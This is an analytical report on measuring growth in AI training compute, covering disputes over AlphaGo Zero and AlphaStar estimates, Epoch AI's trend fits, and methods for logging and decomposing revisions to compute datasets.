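*Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) gives OpenAI's figure for AlphaGo Zero's training compute as 1,860 petaflop/s-days. That is 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1.9 × 10^23 with OpenAI's rounded conversion of 10^20 operations per petaflop/s-day. The rounding may explain why *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (Alex Lyzhov) places Meena, at 1.8 × 10^23, slightly below AlphaGo Zero. With the exact conversion, Meena would be slightly above it. In the spreadsheet behind the 2022 paper,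 AlphaGo Zero was the largest model until August 2021, so its figure there must have been higher than GPT-3's.

| Dataset | AlphaGo Zero (FLOP) | GPT-3 compared with AlphaGo Zero | Doubling time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | 1.6 × 10^23 | 1.9x | 34 months |
| Lyzhov, 2021 | About 2 × 10^23 | 1.5x | 53 months |
| Spreadsheet for the 2022 paper | More than GPT-3 | Below 1x | No growth |

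### Did growth stop in 2018?

Lyzhov argued in April 2021 that OpenAI's trend had ended at about the time OpenAI published it. Compute for the largest runs had doubled less than once in the three years from 2018, compared with about ten doublings in the three years before.

The argument holds whichever estimate of AlphaGo Zero's compute one uses. GPT-3 came out 31 months after AlphaGo Zero and would have needed about 550 times as much compute to fit a trend of doubling every 3.4 months. It would fit only if AlphaGo Zero had used around 5 × 10^20 FLOP, some 300 times less than OpenAI estimated, and no plausible correction is that large.

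However, AlphaGo Zero is a poor starting point for measuring growth, because it was far above OpenAI's trend line and so makes later growth look slow. Lyzhov estimated that staying on that line in April 2021 would have taken a training run of about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 100 times the compute used for GPT-3. Extending the line back to October 2017, when AlphaGo Zero came out, gives about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, and AlphaGo Zero used nearly 30 times that.

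Google's translation system from September 2016 is a more typical starting point. OpenAI estimated its training compute at 79 petaflop/s-days, or 6.8 × 10^21 FLOP. GPT-3 used 44 times as much 44 months later, which is a doubling every eight months. Compute was still growing, but much more slowly than OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months.

The argument was more sensitive to the figure for AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. An earlier online calculation gave 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to keep the trend roughly on track. It assumed that DeepMind had trained 600 agents for 14 days each, with 16 TPUs per agent. Lyzhov thought this misread DeepMind's announcement, in which the 14 days seemed to cover all the agents. Using the details in DeepMind's later paper, 12 agents each trained for 44 days on 32 TPUs, Lyzhov got 2.0 × 10^23 FLOP. A reader then pointed out that Lyzhov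 had confused TPU chips with TPU boards, which hold several chips, and put the figure at 6 × 10^22. The highest estimate is 40 times the lowest, and only the highest is inconsistent with the stall.

Lyzhov was right that OpenAI's rate had ended, but growth in the largest runs paused for only a few years. GPT-4 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3 and came out 34 months later, so compute doubled about every five and a half months.

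### Lohn's slowdown and Epoch AI's reply

In *Scaling AI* (2023), Andrew Lohn found a slowdown using more data. Lohn took Epoch AI's dataset as of November 2023 and kept the models that used at least 10% as much compute as the previous record holder. Epoch AI describes this rule as "within 10%" of the record, which would be far stricter. It would exclude a model with half the record holder's compute, which Lohn's rule includes.

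Lohn used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) to compare a straight line with one that changes slope partway. This score falls as a line fits the data better and rises with each extra parameter, so lower is better. The line with a slowdown scored 32 lower than the straight line. Lohn treats a difference below 2 as insignificant and one between 5 and 10 as strong evidence.

AlphaGo Zero affects this result both as a data point and by setting the threshold for later models. At OpenAI's figure of 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, a later model needs a tenth as much, 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP, to enter the sample. A version of Google's GShard translation model would qualify, since Lyzhov estimated its compute at 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP. If AlphaGo Zero used more than 3 × 10^23 FLOP, as in the 2022 spreadsheet, the threshold would exceed 3 × 10^22 FLOP and the GShard model would fall short.

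Epoch AI objected that Lohn's rule was sensitive to outliers, but also found a slowdown in its own top 10. A line with a change of slope fit the data better than a straight line, by 38 points with the two AlphaGo systems included and by 21 without them. The evidence for a slowdown is therefore weaker without those systems, but still strong. Epoch AI put the change at around 2018 and growth since then at 4.2x per year.

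Lohn and Epoch AI disagreed more about what caused the slowdown. Lohn thought companies were becoming reluctant to spend more because each increase in compute brought a smaller improvement. Epoch AI suggested, without much confidence, that developers before 2018 had been catching up with the hardware already available. Once runs passed about 10^22 FLOP, further growth needed large, dedicated clusters, which took longer to build. Growth of over 4x per year since 2018 would be unlikely if companies had become very reluctant to spend more.

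Lohn also pointed to the lengthening gaps between OpenAI's GPT models, which were about 250, 500 and then 1,000 days. The next gap was shorter, at about 880 days between GPT-4 and GPT-5. These gaps were never a good guide to compute, because OpenAI decides which models get a new number, and GPT-5 very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5.

### Should the AlphaGo systems be left out?

How much it matters that Epoch AI excluded the two AlphaGo systems depends on the kind of line it fitted. These are the most recent growth rates for the top 10, with BIC scores in brackets (only scores in the same column are comparable):

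| Type of line | With both systems | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | 5.3x (239) | 5.3x (222) |
| Slope can change | 3.3x (201) | 4.2x (202) |
| Slope and level can both change | 4.4x (195) | 4.8x (203) |

If only the slope can change, the later part of the line has to start where the earlier part ends. The AlphaGo systems pull that meeting point up, which makes the later slope less steep. Removing them raises the recent rate from 3.3x to 4.2x. If the level can change as well, the later part can start lower, and removing them changes the rate less.

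Epoch AI's article says that the best fit with both AlphaGo systems included gives 3.3x. However, its table gives a better score to the line that also allows a change in level, and a footnote agrees with the table. The best-scoring line in each column gives recent growth of 4.4x with the two systems and 4.2x without them, so excluding them slightly lowers the rate. The increase from 3.3x to 4.2x is still the fairer measure of their influence because it compares the same type of line, but it exaggerates how much Epoch AI's conclusion depended on excluding them.

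Even without the AlphaGo systems, the data don't determine the recent growth rate. The lines that give 4.2x and 4.8x differ in score by less than 2, which is insignificant on Lohn's scale.

Epoch AI's main reason for the exclusion was that most of the two systems' compute went into simulating games. The systems were also isolated, in that nobody trained another game-playing model on that scale. Sevilla and colleagues found that, among models that set a compute record between 2016 and 2022, a straight line explained 93% of the variation without the two systems and only 66% with them. The doubling time fell from 8.5 to 7.5 months. (The text of the same appendix gives about a year with both systems included, which doesn't match its table.)

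The obvious objection is that the researchers chose the exclusion after seeing where the points fell. Removing the two points furthest from a line will nearly always improve the fit, so the better fit isn't independent evidence that those points don't belong. One of Epoch AI's stated reasons, that the two systems "single-handedly warp the trend", is also based on the result.

Epoch AI also did not apply its argument about game simulation consistently. It excluded only the two largest systems that learned by playing games and kept AlphaZero and AlphaStar, which learned the same way. The argument is also weaker now because reasoning models generate some of their own training data. A rule against systems that use most of their compute that way might one day exclude leading language models.

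The objection is weaker against later work. When Epoch AI compared Chinese and other models in January 2025, it left out the same two systems "following previous work", so it hadn't chosen the exclusion to suit the new data. For the 2018–2024 trend, it would be better to publish the rate both with and without the two systems. A language model trend that starts in 2020 avoids the problem because it includes neither system.

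### The current figure

Epoch AI currently estimates that training compute has grown 5x per year since 2020. This matches the 2024 figure of 5.0x for top language models, but Epoch AI's interval has narrowed from 3.1x–7.3x to 4x–6x. In 2024, a trend line that allowed a change in level fitted the data just as well and gave 6.7x.

Small choices in fitting still change the estimated growth rate. For models developed outside China, Epoch AI estimated growth of 4.8x per year by requiring at least ten models on each side of any change in slope. Requiring only five would have given 4.4x. Always choosing the line with the lowest BIC would have given 4.3x, but Epoch AI preferred a simpler line when the scores were close.

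The current rate may also describe growth up to 2025 better than growth since then. Epoch AI says that compute for the top five language models has grown by a factor of about 10,000 since 2020. At 5x per year from January 2020, compute would have grown by that factor by September 2025, and by a factor of about 60,000 by November 2026, when Epoch AI last updated the page.

In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, the compute used in the largest known run grew by 4.3x per year. If nothing larger had appeared by September 2026, the average since GPT-3 would fall to 3.2x per year. Like the similar comparison Lyzhov made in 2021, this one has the weakness of relying on one very large run. It's also weaker evidence than Lyzhov's was, because developers now disclose less and a larger run could easily be missing from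 the list.

### The effect of corrections is unknown

No published comparison appears to measure how much corrections alone have moved a growth rate. Measuring this would require fitting the same models over the same dates with the same rule, once with the old compute figures and once with the new ones. The change from 4.4x to 4.1x for notable models doesn't isolate the effect of corrections, because it also reflects new releases, late additions and changes in which models count as notable. Large effects in opposite directions could also have cancelled out.

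The closest published test involved filling in missing figures rather than correcting existing ones. For its January 2025 comparison, Epoch AI used benchmark scores to estimate compute for 11 important models that had no figure, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Adding them made no noticeable difference to the main results. This result is mildly reassuring about gaps in the data, but the same models could still matter in a smaller sample, such as a top 5.

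Sevilla and colleagues simulated errors in their bootstrap, which shows how much independent mistakes could matter but doesn't measure the effect of real corrections. They reported that few people had suggested corrections since the dataset became public. They didn't take this as a sign that the figures were right, and expected incorrect calculations to be a significant source of error.

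## How are changes recorded today?

A researcher needs both the old and new figures to find out how much corrections have changed a growth rate. Epoch AI publishes the latest version of its table and a changelog that contains no individual figures. It has also kept internal monthly backups. An outsider can usually recover an earlier figure only if somebody saved a copy of the older table.

### Inside the database

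Epoch AI keeps its tables in Airtable, an online database service. Its older guide, last updated in February 2024, describes how staff deal with a disputed figure. Whoever doubts the figure comments on its cell, explaining why and ideally proposing a new estimate. A reviewer decides which value is right, enters it, replies to the comment and closes it. The guide has no step for recording the old value, so that value may survive only in the closed comment or in a backup.

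If nobody can supply a better figure, the reviewer marks the entry "Wrong", a status that Epoch AI introduced in July 2023. Submissions not yet reviewed are "Unverified". The guide's list of notable models leaves out both kinds, along with entries that have a 1 in the "Exclude" field. Epoch AI typically used that field for the smaller members of a model family so that one design would not dominate the statistics. A model could therefore drop out of a trend and return later without any change to its compute figure.

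The free-text notes are the most useful part of the record. Under the older guide, contributors should show their calculation and cite the page of the paper where they found each input. In November 2026, 1,690 of the 3,731 models (45%) had notes. But notes don't always explain the choice of final figure. For Llama 2 70B, they include both the hardware estimate and the operation count, but not the reason the recorded figure lies between them. Somebody probably averaged the two.

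Staff also arrange spot checks from time to time. One item on the guide's checklist for reviewing entries is whether a model uses much more or much less compute than others from the same year. This is a good way to catch a misplaced decimal point but a poor way to catch a mistake that puts a model close to the trend line, so the corrections staff make are unlikely to be a random sample of the errors.

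The backups matter most for finding old values. On the first day of each month, a script saved the full table to Epoch AI's storage. A complete set of backups would date nearly every lasting change to within a month, but it would not show a figure that someone changed and then restored between two backups. The guide is almost three years old, and Epoch AI may have changed the arrangement since.

### What an outsider can see

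Epoch AI updates its public download every day but keeps it at the same web address, so each file replaces the one before. The recommended citation includes an access date but no version number, and the date identifies the version only for someone who saved the file. The documentation's sample code loads the data directly from the live address, so the same program can produce a different growth rate a month later without warning.

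A "last modified" date would at least show which rows had changed. The older guide includes this field, and Airtable fills it in automatically. Epoch AI's field list from November 2026 omits it, but some downloads may still include it, since a copy from March 2026 lists it. One date covers the whole row, so if the monthly citation update counts as a modification, a much-cited paper will always seem to have changed recently, even if its compute figure hasn't changed in years.

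As of May 25, 2026, Epoch AI's changelog had three entries, from June 2024, May 2025 and July 2025. They mostly cover documentation and presentation, such as new definitions of the confidence labels and the order of the columns. The entry closest to a change in the data is from May 2025, when Epoch AI adopted a new formula for the electrical power used in training to handle models that predate modern data centers. The power field had values for 783 models in November 2026, so the new formula could have changed hundreds of rows. The changelog doesn't give the old formula or list the affected rows.

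The older guide's edit history was busier, with eight entries in about seven months. One entry records that staff reviewed the notability labels in October 2023 to find models they had missed, but it doesn't name any models that gained the label.

The database's running total is also of little help in tracking changes. Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, the documentation page on which models qualify, gives a total of 3,545 models on June 13, 2026, and by November 27 there were 3,731. The increase of 186 is a net change, so it could reflect 186 additions and no deletions, or 250 additions and 64 deletions. It also doesn't separate newly released models from older ones added late.

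### Copies that other people saved

*Historical Baseline* (2026) analyzes a dated copy of Epoch AI's data on notable models. An automated pipeline downloaded the data on May 2, 2026, stored the original files unchanged and wrote up the results. The file had 1,011 models, of which 521 had a compute figure.

In the May file, 123 models were labeled as frontier models, but only 113 of them appear in the trend fitted to labeled models. The analysis excludes a model from a compute trend only when its compute figure is missing, so the other ten apparently had none, even though the frontier ranking requires one. Epoch AI may have labeled some models by hand, or removed their compute figures after labeling them.

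The total is also puzzling, because Epoch AI's later switch from the top ten to the top five should have reduced the number of frontier models, yet the database had 138 in November. Perhaps Epoch AI was already applying the narrower rule before it updated the published definition. Or some frontier models may have been missing from the May file because they weren't notable. Comparing that file with the current download row by row would probably explain the total.

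DataHub, which hosts public datasets, last updated its copies of four Epoch AI files on March 19, 2026. Its field list is longer than Epoch AI's own. For the frontier file, it includes the Exclude flag, each row's creation date, and lower and upper bounds for training compute. The creation date would be especially useful because it distinguishes an older model added late from a new release.

DataHub's row counts look wrong, however. It lists about 21,600 entries for the full database, roughly six times Epoch AI's total. If that were right, the 5.72-megabyte file would have only about 265 characters per entry. Most entries include a paper's abstract, and the Llama 2 abstract has more than 600 characters. DataHub probably counted lines of text, and an entry can span several lines. The data may be fine, but anyone using the copy should recount the models.

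The Internet Archive, which saves copies of web pages, is the natural place to look for older versions. Epoch AI's download has a fixed address, so any archived copies would form a dated series. Saved documentation pages show which rules applied at the time but may not include the table itself. Epoch AI has changed its web domain, and until January 2024 it published the data as a Google Sheet, so a thorough search would have to include the old addresses.

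Published research preserves smaller pieces of the data. The older guide lists Our World in Data, a website that publishes charts and data on global problems, as a user of the database. The data behind a chart can preserve dates and compute figures, but usually not the notes that explain them. Stanford HAI's AI Index reports give the exact dates of the data they used, but their yearly totals can't show which models were dropped from the counts between editions.

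### What a revision record would need

Each change would need its own entry, with the old and new values, the date, the cause and the evidence. The entry would also need a permanent identifier. Epoch AI identifies each row by the model's name, but its own documentation spells one name two ways, as "Llama-2 70B" and "Llama 2-70B". A program that matches names exactly would treat a change from one spelling to the other as a deletion and an addition.

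For *Historical Baseline*, the pipeline built its own identifier for each model from the model's name, organization and date, as described in *Data Dictionary*. This distinguishes models that share a name, but it makes revisions harder to track. The identifier changes whenever Epoch AI corrects a release date or edits an organization's name, such as when it changed "Berkeley" to "UC Berkeley".

Here is a specimen entry. The model and all the details are invented.

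| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Permanent identifier | M-04127 |
| Model | Example-2 |
| Field | Training compute |
| Kind of revision | Correction |
| Old value | 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, "Likely", entered August 14, 2024 |
| New value | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, "Confident", entered March 9, 2026 |
| Cause | The developer disclosed that the model is a mixture of experts, with 40 billion of its 200 billion parameters active for each token |
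| Evidence | Page 6 of the developer's technical report, with a link to a saved copy |
| Old calculation | 6 × 200 billion × 2 trillion |
| New calculation | 6 × 40 billion × 2 trillion |
| Fact or rule | New fact; the counting rule stayed the same |
| Other rows affected | Example-2 Chat, a fine-tune that inherits this compute, falls from 2.5 × 10^24 to 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP |

A program could use the two dates to rebuild the table for any past day by picking the value in force for each model on that day. This works only if the log also covers additions, which have no old value, and deletions, which have no new one.

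It's important to record whether a fact or a rule changed, because a new rule can alter hundreds of figures when nobody has learned anything new about the models. For example, the older guide gives training costs in 2020 dollars and uses the developers' own figures where they exist. The current documentation gives costs in 2023 dollars and describes a single estimation method, based on the price of the hardware and its energy use. Someone who compared an old copy of the dataset with a new one might see that nearly every cost had changed and conclude that the early estimates were bad. One log entry for the new rule, linked to every affected row, would prevent that mistake.

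### Official statistics and the capabilities index

National statistics offices commonly publish a policy on when and why they revise their figures. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis, for example, normally publishes three estimates of each quarter's GDP about a month apart, then revises them again in annual updates. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis keeps past versions of many economic series in a public archive called ALFRED, so researchers can look up the GDP figure that was current on a given day.

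Revisions to compute data can't follow a timetable like that. Statistics offices know roughly when late survey returns and tax records will arrive, but nobody knows when a developer will disclose how many chips it used. Dataset maintainers could still adopt a policy of logging every correction, announcing rule changes before they take effect, and keeping old versions available.

Epoch AI has come closer to this with another of its products, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines models' scores on many benchmarks into one number. On November 4, 2026, it published a report by Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry about changing the index's statistical method. According to the summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the change was meant to give better-justified uncertainty estimates and to allow direct comparisons between models. By contrast, dated versions of Epoch AI's FAQ show that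 the frontier rule moved from ten models to five, but they don't include the date of the change or the reason for it.

Epoch AI also warns users that an ECI score may shift when the data for that model haven't changed. This happens because Epoch AI estimates all the scores together. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the scale fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places every other model relative to those two:

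ECI = 130 + 20 × (x − s) / (g − s)

Here x is the model's score before scaling, s is Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and g is GPT-5's. If s is 1 and g is 3, a model with an x of 4 has an ECI of 160. If new benchmark results raise g to 3.2 while s and x stay the same, that model's ECI falls to 157.3. GPT-5's ECI stays at 150, even though only its unscaled score changed.

For an index like the ECI, it would be better to save the whole set of scores and the settings behind it. A log of changes to each row would be of little use, since every new fit could alter most of the scores. Most compute figures change one at a time, so a log suits them. But the frontier label, like an ECI score, depends on other models' figures, so a good archive would include both a log and complete copies of the table.

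The index's code is in a public repository, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists the old and new versions of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, separately, so users can tell which version a score came from. A model's compute field, however, holds only one figure. Epoch AI's first, higher estimate for Grok 3 survived because Epoch AI had published it elsewhere.

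### What better records would cost

Saving old versions would take little storage. Daily full copies, at 5.72 megabytes each, would take about 2.1 gigabytes a year before compression, and monthly copies would take 69 megabytes. A program could compare each copy with the previous one and list every change with its old value, new value and date. If Epoch AI still has its monthly backups, it could publish a history going back several years without asking anyone to remember why a figure changed.

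Explaining the changes would take staff time. If the database had 300 corrections a year and each took ten minutes to explain, that would be 50 hours of work. Both numbers are guesses, and a difficult case could take an afternoon. Staff might also put off small corrections if each one required paperwork, and leaving a mistake in the table is worse than correcting it without an explanation.

A detailed log could also make rough figures look more precise than they are. Suppose an estimate labeled "Likely", which allows for an error of ten times either way, changes from 1.0 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The change is only 0.08 orders of magnitude, while either value could be off by a full order of magnitude. A dated entry with a source and two significant figures might still suggest that the new value is much better than the old one.

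A program could log every change, and staff could reasonably explain only some of them, such as those larger than a factor of two or those that move a model across a legal threshold. Staff would also need to explain small changes when many are made at once for the same reason. Raising the assumed utilization from 30% to 40% increases a hardware estimate by a third, which hardly matters for one "Likely" model. But if Epoch AI did this for every recent model and left the older ones alone, the fitted growth rate would rise, even though each change was too small to require an explanation on its own.

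## How can drift between versions be measured?

Economists have studied revised data for decades, because governments publish early estimates of output and employment and then change them. Analysts can adapt economists' methods to training compute by taking copies of a table from two dates, matching the models between them, sorting the changes by cause and calculating how much each cause changed the fitted growth rate.

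### Old versions of economic data

Croushore and Stark (2001), in *A real-time data set for macroeconomists*, describe a collection of US economic data as it stood in the middle of each quarter since November 1965. The collection took eight years to build. Finding out which figures had been public on each date was harder than typing them in, because old publications often didn't date their revisions. The Philadelphia Fed's *Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists* now offers the complete history of each variable for download.

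The St. Louis Fed's archive, ALFRED, has done similar work since 2006. The FRED Blog's *What can ALFRED do for you?* gives the example of US employment in September 2017, which Hurricanes Harvey and Irma probably affected. The first release showed a loss of 33,000 jobs, but later releases showed gains of as much as 38,000.

Economists usually arrange such data in a table with a row for each date described and a column for each vintage. Every new vintage adds a column and usually a row, so the filled cells form a triangle. (The IMF's 2017 manual on quarterly national accounts swaps the rows and columns.) Croushore (2009), in *Frontiers of Real-Time Data Analysis*, uses US output as an example. In November 1965, the figure for the third quarter of that year was $609.1 billion. By February 1966 it was $613.0 billion, and the fourth quarter had its first figure, $621.7 billion.

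Stanford HAI's counts of notable AI models, which come from two vintages of Epoch AI's data, make a very small triangle:

| Release year | March 2025 vintage | February 2026 vintage |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 61 | 98 |
| 2025 | – | 95 |

In the last column, the count fell by 3% from 2024 to 2025. But the 2024 models had been out for at least a year by then, so Epoch AI had more time to find them. On the diagonal, where each count was made within three months of the end of the year, the count rose by 56%. Neither comparison is perfect, because Epoch AI may also have become faster at finding models.

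Averaging over several years may not remove the effect of revisions. Croushore and Stark found that US business investment grew 5.7% a year from the end of 1989 to the end of 1994 in the 1995 vintage of the data, but only 2.7% in the 1999 vintage. Much of the difference came from a new way of calculating price-adjusted totals. Croushore and Stark (2003), in *A Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists*, then checked whether the results of key economic studies held up on other vintages. Refitting a trend to old copies of a compute dataset would be the same kind of check.

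### News or noise?

Mankiw and Shapiro (1986), in *News or Noise?*, distinguish two kinds of revision. A revision removes noise if the first estimate was the true value plus a random error. It adds news if the first estimate was the best possible forecast from the evidence then available.

If first estimates are noisy, an unusually high one is probably high partly by mistake, so it tends to be revised down. If they are good forecasts that already use everything known at the time, a high first estimate doesn't help predict the revision. Revisions that remove noise also make the figures less spread out, while revisions that add new information make them more spread out, because good forecasts vary less than the values they forecast.

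Mankiw and Shapiro ran these tests on US output growth for 29 quarters from late 1975 to the end of 1982. The revisions were large. If the estimate made 15 days after a quarter showed no growth, there was an 18% chance that the final figure would be above 2% a year. But the early estimates didn't predict the direction of the revisions, and neither did interest rates or stock prices, so Mankiw and Shapiro concluded that the revisions were news, though they warned that their sample was small. According to Croushore, revisions to the US money supply removed noise instead, and some series show a mixture of both.

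For compute data, "high" has to mean high for the model's release date, since newer models nearly always have larger figures. The test is a regression on the models that researchers have re-estimated:

r = a + b × g

Here r is the change in log10 compute between the two vintages, and g is how far the old figure was above the trend line, in orders of magnitude (OOM). If revisions are news, a and b should both be about zero. If they remove noise, b should be negative:

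b = −(noise variance) / (true variance + noise variance)

Suppose true figures vary around the trend with a standard deviation of 0.6 orders of magnitude, and errors have a standard deviation of 0.3, which is roughly what Epoch AI's "Confident" label implies. Then b is −0.09 / (0.36 + 0.09), or −0.2. A model listed at ten times the trend would, on average, have used 37% less compute than listed.

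Compute figures probably contain both kinds of error, news and noise. When a paper doesn't name its chip, using the average chip speed for that year gives a cautious forecast, so a revision based on the actual chip adds new information. Estimating compute from benchmark scores is more likely to add noise, because chance variation in the scores carries over into the estimate. Analysts should therefore run the news-or-noise test separately for each estimation method.

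With the numbers above, the test would need about 32 re-estimated models to have an 80% chance of detecting the noise at the usual 5% significance level. The public record contains far fewer, and Grok 3 is the only clear case among recent large models.

Comparing the spread of the old and new figures is less reliable than the regression. Epoch AI's reviewers are more likely to catch mistakes that put a model far from the trend, so the corrected figures may be less spread out than the true ones.

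### Matching and sorting the models

Epoch AI identifies each row by the model's name, so the first step is to match rows across versions by name. A second pass can catch renamed models by matching the leftover rows on their links to papers or announcements, which 3,690 of the 3,731 models had in November 2026. Models of different sizes in the same family often share a paper, so this pass should also compare parameter counts. Somebody then has to check the remaining rows by hand.

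Once the rows match, each change goes into one of five groups:

- **New release:** The model is only in the newer copy and came out after the date of the older one.
- **Late addition:** The model is only in the newer copy but came out well before the date of the older one. A model that was already listed but has just received its first compute figure affects the trend in the same way, though it's worth counting separately.
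- **Correction:** The model is in both copies with different compute figures, and the same training runs count towards each figure.
- **Linking:** The compute figure changed because the maintainers recorded a different base model or changed which earlier runs count.
- **Reclassification:** The model moved into or out of the category under study. Rows that the maintainers deleted can go here too, as long as the analyst labels them.

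A new link between a model and its base model is the hardest change to recognise from the compute total alone. DataHub's copy of Epoch AI's frontier file has separate fields for the base model's compute, the fine-tuning compute and the compute used for distillation or synthetic data. If a model's total rose by exactly its base model's compute, the cause is almost certainly a new link.

A model can change category between versions because the data changed or because the classification rule did. An analyst can separate these effects by applying the old rule to both versions of the dataset, then the new rule to both. Mankiw and Shapiro avoided a similar problem by using output figures that the US government had recalculated with one set of definitions.

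### Measuring the changes

For each model in both copies, the size of the revision is

r = log10(new figure) − log10(old figure)

The revision of Grok 3's training compute from 4.64 × 10^26 to 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP gives an r of −0.12. The mean of r shows whether revisions tend to go up or down, while the mean absolute revision shows how large they are, regardless of sign. The two can differ greatly. In the IMF's example, which uses made-up growth rates, the mean revision from the first estimate to the second is −0.04 percentage points, but the mean absolute revision is 0.26.

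Stanford HAI's yearly counts of notable models for 2016 to 2024 show the same thing with real data. Between the two versions, the count for each year rose by an average of 3.7 models, while the mean absolute change was 9.4. The total rose by only 33, from 612 to 645, but at least 26 models left the yearly counts and at least 59 entered them.

Most compute figures don't change between versions, so the average change across all matched models can be tiny even when a few corrections are large. The share of figures that changed and the average size of those changes should be reported separately.

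Croushore and Stark also plotted the log differences between vintages against the date each value describes. For compute, the slope of this plot shows how much corrections changed the growth rate. If both copies contain the same models and release dates, the slope of a line fitted to r against release date exactly equals the change in the trend's slope.

The next step is to fit the trend to each copy with the same rule, once using all models and once using only those released before the older copy's date. The second comparison leaves out new releases, so it measures drift in the data on earlier models.

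One can test whether the drift is larger than chance by drawing random samples of models, using the same sample for both vintages, and recording the difference between the two slopes each time. Comparing the two published confidence intervals is a poor test, because the vintages share most of their models.

### An invented example with six models

Suppose an analyst has copies of a dataset from June 2023 and June 2025. All the models and figures here are invented.

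| Model | Released in January | Old copy (FLOP) | New copy (FLOP) | log10, old | log10, new | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2020 | 10^23 | 10^23 | 23.0 | 23.0 | None |
| B | 2021 | 5 × 10^23 | 5 × 10^23 | 23.7 | 23.7 | Renamed "B-1" |
| C | 2022 | 10^25 | 10^24 | 25.0 | 24.0 | Correction |
| D | 2023 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 25.0 | 25.0 | None |
| E | 2023 | – | 2 × 10^24 | – | 24.3 | Late addition |
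| F | 2025 | – | 2 × 10^26 | – | 26.3 | New release |

A program that matched only names would count one model as removed and three as added. After the analyst links B to B-1, there are four matched models. Only one of them changed, by −1.0, so the mean revision is −0.25 and the mean absolute revision is 0.25.

The fitted slope falls from 0.730 to 0.635 OOM per year, or from 5.4x to 4.3x. To find out why, the analyst refits the line with every combination of the three changes:

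| Changes applied | Models | Slope (OOM per year) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (old copy) | 4 | 0.730 | 5.4x |
| Correction | 4 | 0.630 | 4.3x |
| Late addition | 5 | 0.559 | 3.6x |
| New release | 5 | 0.649 | 4.5x |
| Correction and late addition | 5 | 0.529 | 3.4x |
| Correction and new release | 5 | 0.662 | 4.6x |
| Late addition and new release | 6 | 0.613 | 4.1x |
| All three (new copy) | 6 | 0.635 | 4.3x |

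Applying the correction first lowers the slope by 0.100, while applying it last raises the slope by 0.022, from 0.613 to 0.635.

This happens because a correction's effect depends on the model's release date relative to the average release date. In the old copy, that average is July 2021. C came out later, so lowering its figure makes the line flatter. Adding E and F moves the average to about May 2022, after C's release, so lowering C's figure then makes the line steeper.

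The new release, F, can also raise or lower the slope. The line from the old copy, extended to 2025, reaches about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so adding F, at 2 × 10^26 FLOP, lowers the slope. After the correction and the late addition, the extended line reaches only about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so adding F raises the slope.

No order is obviously the right one. The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, solves this by averaging each change's effect over all possible orders. Shorrocks (2013), in *Decomposition procedures for distributional analysis*, used it to divide up measures such as inequality, and Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, explain how to calculate it. Three changes can come in six orders:

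| Order | Correction | Late addition | New release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction, late addition, new release | −0.100 | −0.101 | +0.105 |
| Correction, new release, late addition | −0.100 | −0.027 | +0.032 |
| Late addition, correction, new release | −0.029 | −0.171 | +0.105 |
| Late addition, new release, correction | +0.022 | −0.171 | +0.054 |
| New release, correction, late addition | +0.014 | −0.027 | −0.081 |
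| New release, late addition, correction | +0.022 | −0.036 | −0.081 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **−0.029** | **−0.089** | **+0.022** |

The three averages add up to the total change of −0.095, apart from rounding. The late addition accounts for most of the fall, although the tenfold correction stands out more in the table of models.

The same result comes from a weighted average of the effects. For the correction, the weights are one third when it comes first, one sixth when it follows only the late addition, one sixth when it follows only the new release, and one third when it comes last:

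(−0.100) / 3 + (−0.029) / 6 + 0.014 / 6 + 0.022 / 3 ≈ −0.029

With all five kinds of change there are 120 orders, but only 32 different combinations to fit, which takes a computer almost no time.

The averages depend on how the analyst groups the changes. Audoly and colleagues note that the method can treat several inputs as one group. If the late addition and the new release are grouped as "models that entered the table", the correction's share changes from −0.029 to −0.039. Choosing the groups before looking at the results would prevent an analyst from picking the most convenient answer.

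The change in the headline rate also understates how much the record of earlier models changed. Using only models released before June 2023, the slope falls from 0.730 to 0.529, or from 5.4x to 3.4x per year. Averaged over the two possible orders of applying the changes, the correction accounts for 0.065 of that fall and the late addition for 0.136. F then raises the overall rate to 4.3x, so comparing only the two headline rates would miss about half of the drift.

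### What the dated copies show

*Historical Baseline* uses a copy of Epoch AI's notable models dataset from May 2, 2026, which has 1,011 models. On November 27, Epoch AI's documentation listed a count of 1,128 models that met at least one notability criterion. That would be a net increase of 117, or 12%, in under seven months. The two counts may not be exactly comparable, since the download could omit some models that meet a criterion. It is also impossible to tell from the counts alone how many of the 117 were new releases.

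The growth rate in *Historical Baseline* can't be compared directly with older ones. *Historical Baseline* reports 5.97x per year for the top 10 models since 2018, while Epoch AI published 4.2x in May 2024. Epoch AI ranked each model against every earlier one and left out two AlphaGo systems. *Historical Baseline* ranks each model only against those released in the preceding year, which is a much easier standard to meet. Over the whole period, 245 models meet it, about twice the 123 that Epoch AI had labeled as frontier models.

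Another rule in *Historical Baseline*, which keeps only models with at least 10^23 FLOP, gives a far lower growth rate of 2.0x per year since 2018 from the same file. The rule excludes most early models, which raises the start of the trend line much more than the end. Differences this large could easily hide the effect of corrections, so an analyst has to apply the same rule to both copies instead of comparing published rates.

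DataHub's copy of the notable models data is 44 days older than the one in *Historical Baseline*. It lists fields for names, release dates, compute, base models and notability criteria, which are enough to classify most of the changes. Together with the current download, the two copies would give three versions from 2026 to compare. Comparisons of the newest models would need care, because the May file had compute figures for only two models from 2026.

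### Where compute data differ from economic statistics

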